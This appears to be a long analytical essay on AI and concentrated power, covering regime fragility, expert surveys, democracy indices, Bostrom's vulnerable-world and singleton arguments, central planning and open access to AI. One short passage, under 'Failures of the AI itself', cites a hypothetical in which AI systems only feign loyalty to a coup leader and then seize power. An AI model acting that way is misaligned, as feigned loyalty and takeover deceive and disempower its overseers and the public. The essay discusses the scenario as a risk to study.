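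Bad decisions do not necessarily end a regime. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and the Communist Party stayed in power. Distorted information is a good reason to expect an AI-backed dictatorship to govern badly, but a weaker reason to expect it to fall, especially if hungry people cannot organise.

### Rival states

Foreign intervention removed only 5% of the rulers in Svolik's table, but other countries also threaten autocracies less directly. They shelter exiles, broadcast news and show people that life could be better. East Germans could watch West German television, and their government fell within months of Hungary opening its border with Austria. States that fall behind in technology are also at a disadvantage in military competition.

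Caplan thinks the risk of lasting totalitarian rule depends heavily on the number of independent countries. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a book chapter that he quoted on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Elsewhere in the chapter, he lowered this to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall and raised it to 25% if only one country remains. He therefore distrusts world government even as a protection against other global dangers.

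Fast progress in AI could give one country the power to dominate the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a country one year behind would face weapons about ten years more advanced than its own. Lawmaking and treaty negotiations would not speed up nearly as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across several democracies beforehand, and to agree on how to share power while no one has a decisive lead.

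Progress may not be uneven enough for one country to dominate the rest. Research that needs slow or expensive experiments will probably speed up less, and a rival might copy or steal the leader's systems. A country with nuclear weapons could also deter an attack by a more advanced country for some time. Rivalry therefore makes lasting control of the whole world much less likely than lasting control of a single country.

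It offers less protection to people inside that country. North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948, through two hereditary successions and a severe famine, next to a far richer South Korea. Its nuclear weapons discourage invasion, and China's support has helped it survive. Rival governments often prefer a stable dictatorship to the war or refugees that might follow its collapse.

### Failures of the AI itself

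A government that automates its police and administration also depends on the software. *Strong Yet Brittle*, from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a research group, argues that digital authoritarianism will become a regime's "Achilles' Heel" as well as a strength. A flaw in one widely used program could disable thousands of cameras or robots at once, whereas thousands of human police officers are unlikely to become unable to work simultaneously. Foreign intelligence services would spend heavily to find such a flaw.

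A regime could protect itself by using several independent AI systems, but this is expensive, and the systems might obey different people. It could also keep human police in reserve, but this would preserve some of the dependence on people that AI was supposed to remove.

The AI might also have aims of its own. Forethought considers a scenario in which a leader carries out a successful coup using AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and the systems later take power from the leader. This would end the ruler's control without returning any power to the public.

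### How likely people think it is

Caplan's 5% is a personal judgement that he admitted involves a lot of guesswork. Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with global risks, used "a highly simplified calculation" to put the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Neither number comes from counting past cases, because no regime has had the technology in question.

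For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers in late 2023 how much concern various outcomes deserved over the next thirty years. For authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% answered "substantial" or "extreme", compared with 71% for AI worsening economic inequality and 86% for the spread of false information.

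The survey is now three years old, and AI has advanced faster than many of its respondents expected. Only about 15% of those invited took part. The 73% is not an estimate of probability, because a concerned researcher may think an outcome unlikely but terrible. When Grace and colleagues asked for forecasts, the answers depended heavily on the wording. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of every occupation at 2116.

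A newer survey found that many AI experts had little trust in the institutions that might prevent abuse. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States. Just over half had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and a similar share had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. Overall, the experts were still far more optimistic about AI than the public was.

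Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveys a broader group, including technology executives, academics and campaigners. In *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), which its predecessor produced with Pew, 56% of 540 respondents thought that by 2035 machines would not be designed to let people easily control most decisions that involve technology. Many wrote that companies and governments would have little reason to share that control. In *Being Human in 2035* (2025), half of about 300 respondents expected AI to change human life about equally for better and worse, while 23% expected mostly harm and 16% mostly benefit. The centre invites people it knows of and publishes the answers of those who reply, so the percentages don't represent experts in general and are less useful than the respondents' written reasons.

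### Democracy indices

Democracy has been declining by the best-known measures. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* reported a twentieth consecutive year of decline in global freedom, with scores falling in 54 countries and rising in 35. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* found that nearly three quarters of the world's people live in autocracies. For the first time in more than fifty years, it did not classify the United States as a liberal democracy, its highest category.

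These figures rely heavily on expert judgement. V-Dem usually asks at least five specialists about each question in each country, and a statistical model adjusts for the fact that some are stricter than others. The model cannot correct a mistake that most of the specialists share, such as excessive gloom after years of bad news. The share of people living in autocracies also depends on how India is classified. V-Dem counts it as an autocracy, while many Indians and some scholars consider it a flawed democracy. Counting India's 1.4 billion people as living in a democracy would reduce the share to less than 60%.

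In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. V-Dem's researchers replied that such counts miss the methods modern leaders use, such as pressuring judges and buying up newspapers. Both sides have a point, and AI surveillance would make their disagreement harder to settle. If the police quietly break up an opposition, there is no stolen election to count, and outside experts may not notice that the opposition is missing.

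The indices are relevant to the risk because they describe the governments that would get more powerful AI, but they cannot show that AI caused the decline or that the decline will continue. Expert forecasts do not settle either question. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 political experts over nearly two decades and found that simple rules, such as assuming that present trends would continue, often did better than the experts. Those experts were predicting familiar events such as elections and wars, usually only a few years ahead.

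## Moral and political arguments for and against concentrated power

Most people who write about concentrated power want to prevent it, but some think a small group with great power could keep everyone else safe or govern them better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most careful argument of this kind, though he also regards a permanent world dictatorship as one of the worst things that could happen to humanity.

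### Monitoring everyone to prevent disaster

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If it had required only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, an angry student could have destroyed a city.

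The argument has three premises:

1. If technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
2. Under present conditions, states cannot reliably stop individuals, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
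3. Milder measures, such as deterrence or limits on particular materials, cannot protect against every technology of this kind.

General protection would therefore require both much stronger policing and much stronger global governance, although either alone would be enough against some dangers. Bostrom calls the first premise an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he said AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from that level of danger.

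The third premise rests partly on a calculation of how much the risk would fall if half as many people wanted destruction. Bostrom thinks a cut of 5–10% is more plausible than 50%, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would take. If the world has 10,000 such people, halving their number helps only if a disaster needs between 5,000 and 10,000 of them. There are about 13 doublings between 1 and 10,000, so if the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of them, the chance that halving helps is about 1 in 13.

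Bostrom illustrates strong policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a pendant with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send the police. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost about 1% of world GDP.

Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost because of the base-rate problem. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, or at least 8,200 people worldwide. A system that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would miss 82 attackers and flag 82 million innocent people, about 10,000 for each attacker it caught. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.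 Even that ratio would require false alarms to be a hundred times rarer.

Bostrom also warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and make people "guarded and blandly conventional". A government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but a later ruler could then turn it on, a danger he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that a system designed with safeguards in calm times may be less dangerous than one a frightened government builds in a crisis. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

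### Targeted limits and accountable monitoring

Some protections against engineered diseases do not require cameras in people's homes. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines, and that some laboratories could run background checks on their staff. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that widespread genetic sequencing of viruses would make it very hard for a new disease to spread unnoticed. Bostrom objects that such measures cover only particular dangers and may stop working. That is true, but they restrict freedom only a little, and no technology known today requires the Panopticon.

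Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that most dangerous inventions have technological antidotes. Better vaccines and protective equipment, for example, would protect against bioterrorism as surely as surveillance would. Faster progress on many fronts would therefore be safer than slow progress, because the antidote would be more likely to arrive in time. Tabarrok also thinks at least 15% of people would resist a global surveillance state, so suppressing them could be a catastrophe on the scale Bostrom wants to prevent.

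*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* overstates Bostrom's position, as one commenter points out. Bostrom says every state must monitor its citizens, or find some equally reliable safeguard, if a single malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions. He does not say that a slight chance of the vulnerable world hypothesis being true would require this. The essay's argument about antidotes also assumes that each antidote exists and that people can deploy it before an attack, but nobody has found one for nuclear explosions in eighty years.

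Surveillance could also create the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence about terrorists, and Bostrom's own calculation also weakens Ćirković's argument, since doubling the number of would-be destroyers would raise the risk by much less than double. Ćirković also proposes mapping which lines of research lead towards dangerous technologies before anyone reaches them, and this proposal does not depend on the effect.

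Others want surveillance that reveals less. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) describes a way to find an unknown suspect in encrypted records. If police want to know whose phone was near three bank robberies, the method compares encrypted lists of the phones near each one and decrypts only the numbers that appear on all three, so police never learn who else was nearby. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) generalises the idea to tools that share only the information a particular purpose needs. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He finds it encouraging that most existing systems have had little outside oversight, because designers have not yet tried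 many of the obvious improvements.

These methods work best when the question is narrow. "Which phone was at all three banks?" has a definite answer, but answering "Is anyone preparing something terrible?" requires a system that examines everything. An AI could do this and then erase its memory, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests. People would still have to trust whoever decides what the AI looks for and installs its updates.

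### A single world authority

Better policing inside each country would not stop governments from attacking one another, but a "singleton" could. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. That agency could be an elected world government, a dictator, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces.

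The main argument for concentrated power is that it could end arms races. If two rivals each spend $200 billion a year on weapons that cancel out, both would gain by cutting their spending to $50 billion each, but each fears that the other would cheat. An authority that could inspect and punish both would remove that fear and save them a total of $300 billion a year. Bostrom notes that the Cold War powers could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by giving up nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort brought only limited cuts. A singleton created early enough might also prevent the Big Brother scenario by stopping one state or elite from using a technological lead to take everything.

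A bad singleton would be dangerous because it would have no rival states to put pressure on it, as bad governments do today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two routes to world government: agreement between the major powers, and dominance by one country or coalition. The route would affect who controls the resulting government. Bostrom's safety argument does not require agreement, the better route. He writes that a superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would, in theory, be enough. Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that a "global security elite" could pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

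Cadell Last makes a similar objection in a passage in P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain*. Bostrom had spoken at the United Nations about the dangers of machine learning and the need to control it. Last thinks this approach leads to "tightly controlled and hierarchically centralized elite groups", perhaps a global state that develops advanced technology in secret and stops everyone else from developing it openly. Last is equally critical of the belief that free markets will produce a good outcome by themselves, and wants open, distributed institutions instead.

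This is a one-sided reading of Bostrom, since a singleton could be democratic and contain many self-governing societies. But Last may be right about what would happen in practice, because the security service of a powerful state would probably be best placed to build a world authority quickly. Last's open networks also have a problem, because somebody would have to stop members from using the shared machines to build weapons.

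Bostrom has since proposed a less centralised arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. These companies would have shareholders all over the world and strong protection against nationalisation. Investors in rival countries would then have something to lose from a conflict. On the Gini scale of inequality, where 1 means one person owns everything, he estimates that the world's shareholdings score about 0.90–0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans would score 0.96, because the other 95.8% of humanity would own nothing.

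The comparison is fair about who would receive the profit but much less informative about who would have control. In Bostrom's illustration, each share in one class carries 1,000 votes, so the holders of a million such shares could outvote the holders of 999 million ordinary ones. Anthropic already has investors on several continents, yet seven founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes. A promise never to nationalise would also remove one of the public's few defences against the owners. A public body would avoid that problem, but *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) finds that a body able to control AGI would face "immense challenges".

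### Planning and expert rule

Another argument for concentrated power is that AI could help a small group govern better than markets and voters do. Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) makes the classic objection that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among people who know the conditions at a particular time and place, such as a shipper who knows which vessel is about to sail half empty. Prices convey the part that others need. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why.

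The economist Oskar Lange argued in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) that computers made central planning workable, since a machine could solve a planned economy's equations in under a second. Jack Ma said in 2016 that abundant data would make the planned economy "increasingly big" over the next thirty years. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig develop the argument most fully in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They argue that AI makes central decisions more efficient because it can record knowledge once held only in workers' heads and process far more of it than any manager could. This applies to companies as well as states. A retailer that plans for a billion customers from one headquarters fits the version of the Big Brother scenario in which power belongs to owners.

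Faster computing does not stop people from exaggerating what they need. A planner with 100 generators might ask 100 clinics how many they need. Most need one but ask for three to be safe, and the planner can't tell which requests are real. A price of $10,000 would discourage exaggeration, but it would also let a luxury hotel outbid a poor clinic. AI could do better than either method by checking each clinic's patient numbers and record of power cuts, so planners have a stronger case on this point than they did in 1945.

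Planning is harder for things nobody has tried. Before anyone sold smartphones, no database recorded how many people wanted one. A planner can run experiments, but an idea the planner thinks is silly will not be tried anywhere, whereas an inventor in a market needs only one willing investor. The economy would also become harder to plan as the companies and people in it started using AI.

In an essay on Principia Cybernetica Web, Francis Heylighen adds an argument from control theory to the point about missing feedback. According to Ashby's law of requisite variety, a system can handle only as many kinds of disturbance as it has responses for. A ministry with ten standard remedies will fail in a country with a thousand different local problems. Heylighen concludes that a society should let its members make as many of their own decisions as possible. This is a good argument against human bureaucracies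 but a weaker one against AI, which could write a different plan for every village. The law alone therefore does not show that the villagers must decide.

The better reason to let people decide is that a plan needs a goal. An AI might calculate how much extra income a village would get from a dam, but not whether the income is worth losing the valley. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right to competent rule, much as patients have a right to a competent surgeon, and that this could justify giving knowledgeable people more votes. But a surgeon also needs the patient's consent. David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) argues more generally that knowing the right answer does not give a person the right to be in charge.

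### Large fortunes and company-style government

Defenders of large fortunes argue that rich individuals can back ideas that committees reject. Elon Musk put about $100 million of his own money into the rocket company SpaceX, whose first three launches failed. Customers can gain far more from such bets than the investor does. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created. Hayek made a political argument in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that people with independent means can support unpopular causes.

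These are good arguments for many rich people, but not for a few people with enormous fortunes. Musk's original investment in SpaceX was less than 0.04% of the $260 billion he was worth in 2024. Larger projects rarely depend on one fortune. Anthropic, for example, raised its money from hundreds of companies, funds and governments. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Innovation and Top Income Inequality* (2019) that American states with more innovation had both higher top income shares and more social mobility. The link with mobility was weaker where lobbying was heavier, which suggests that established fortunes can keep newcomers out.

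In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) doubts that extreme concentration would produce any growth. If people expect machines to outcompete them, they may stop learning difficult skills, and elites may stop paying for schools, as in the intelligence curse. Carvalho presents this as unlikely but catastrophic, and his main remedies are competition policy and changes to political institutions.

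The argument from order goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) defended an all-powerful sovereign as the alternative to civil war. Its best-known current advocate is Curtis Yarvin, an American software developer who began blogging as Mencius Moldbug in 2007. Yarvin wants states to work like companies. Shareholders would own the country and choose a board, which would appoint a chief executive with full power over the government. In *Patchwork* (2008), he imagines thousands of such states competing for residents, who could move between them but not vote. If soldiers rebelled, the shareholders could disable the army's weapons through cryptographic locks.

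Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) helps make sense of Yarvin's proposal. A bandit passing through takes everything, but one who settles down and expects to tax next year's harvest has a reason to leave farmers their seed and protect them from other bandits. An owner who can sell the country has a reason to care about what it will be worth long after his death. Singapore, which combined firm rule with fast growth, is a favourite example.

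Other countries with firm rulers did much worse. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that countries that became democracies were about 20% richer after 25 years than they would otherwise have been. Governments run by companies have a poor record too. The East India Company, which ruled Bengal on behalf of shareholders in London, kept collecting land taxes through the famine of 1770, in which millions of people may have died. Companies also fail often, which is a greater risk for residents, who depend on one government, than for investors, who can spread their money across many companies.

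AI makes the proposal more dangerous because the owners would treat residents well only while they were profitable, and AI could make many of them unprofitable. Yarvin saw this problem, and *Patchwork* suggests permanent solitary confinement with a virtual-reality headset for people who could not support themselves. He calls this a humane alternative to genocide. However seriously he meant it, the suggestion follows from running a state for profit. These people could not easily leave either, since no other profit-seeking state would have a reason to admit them.

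### Objections to kind and able rulers

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to concentrated power even if the rulers were kind and competent. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave with a gentle master is not free, even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time and the slave has to keep the master happy. Pettit calls this condition domination. People who lived comfortably on payments from AI owners would be in a similar position if the owners could stop the payments whenever they liked.

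Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply to Pettit that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will certainly never interfere takes away very little of it. If an automated regime used unalterable software to guarantee everyone an income, its rulers could no longer threaten to withdraw that income and Pettit's objection would be much weaker, although nobody could correct the software either.

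Karl Popper thought that the ability to correct mistakes mattered more than finding the best rulers. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he proposed asking how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. Good rulers also make mistakes. Sweden, a widely admired democracy, sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s, many of them under pressure, because respected experts thought it would improve the population. It later changed the law and paid compensation. If able rulers have a 5% chance of such a mistake each decade, the chance of at least one in a century is about 40%, and a government that nobody can remove or argue with might never correct it.

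Bostrom's singleton could avoid some of this by holding elections and letting different societies live by different rules. The objection therefore applies to unaccountable rule rather than to every central authority.

Privacy helps people discover which rules are mistaken. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging service Signal, argued in *We Should All Have Something to Hide* (2013) that perfect enforcement of such laws would have prevented their repeal, because few people would have known from experience that they were wrong. Helbing (2013), in *From Technology-Driven Society to Socially Oriented Technology*, worries that surveillance will cause self-censorship just when the economy needs creative thinkers. Kind rulers would not remove this pressure, since people also hide unfinished ideas from neighbours and employers.

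David Brin's *The Transparent Society* (1998) proposes that citizens should be able to watch officials as closely as officials watch them. Such mutual scrutiny would expose some abuses, but as the security expert Bruce Schneier replied, it does not make the two sides equal. A citizen who learns a police officer's secrets can only complain, because the citizen lacks the officer's power to make an arrest.

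That leaves the question of who oversees those in power. Carvalho raises it through an animated film in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the United States. Most viewers take the yogurt to represent AI, but Carvalho suggests it could also represent the people who control the AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that surveillance could catch groups plotting a coup. This safeguard would not work if the plotters ran the surveillance.

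Bostrom suggests guarding against abuse with a system that works only when several independent parties give permission. If one body controls the system and has a 20% chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control, the risk is 20%. If five bodies each carry that risk and four must give permission, the risk falls to about 0.7%. This assumes that the five risks are independent, which they would not be if one president appointed all five bodies. The arrangement also lets any two bodies block a search that might prevent a massacre.

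### Who should have access to powerful AI

If nobody can be trusted with a monopoly on powerful AI, one alternative is to prevent the monopoly by spreading AI widely. Newspapers, opposition parties and small countries with their own models would depend less on what a government or large company allowed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, describes local governments and researchers in Kenya, Nigeria and India building health and farming tools from open-weight models. Critics it cites reply that such users often still rely on other people's cloud computers and data.

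Wide access to AI also helps people who want to do harm. If one person in a million would use AI to commit mass murder, a model with 100,000 users would probably have no such users, while a model with a billion users would have about a thousand. A developer can block dangerous customers from its own service but cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom judged the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial and the longer-term effects much harder to assess.

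Much depends on whether defences can keep up with new weapons. Buterin is hopeful, partly because AI that could invent terrible weapons within a few years could also help people build defences much faster than governments do now. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If defences had a 90% chance of stopping each of ten unrelated threats, they would have only a 35% chance of stopping all ten. The paper also suggests that a world with broad access to advanced AI may need more surveillance to stay safe, so wide access could lead back to the Panopticon.

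Developers could share most AI abilities widely and restrict a few, such as help with designing viruses, though the two sides often argue as if access were all or nothing. People could still use AI to check official statistics, find corruption in public contracts or defend a newspaper's computers. These uses are not lethal, and they restrain rulers who rely on machines more than the ability to make an engineered disease, which has little effect on such rulers. Restricting selected abilities is easier with a model that people use over the internet than with one they can download and modify. It would also give someone the power to decide which abilities are too dangerous to share. A government might try to add encryption or help with organising a strike to the list of restricted abilities, so the list would have to be public and open to challenge in court.
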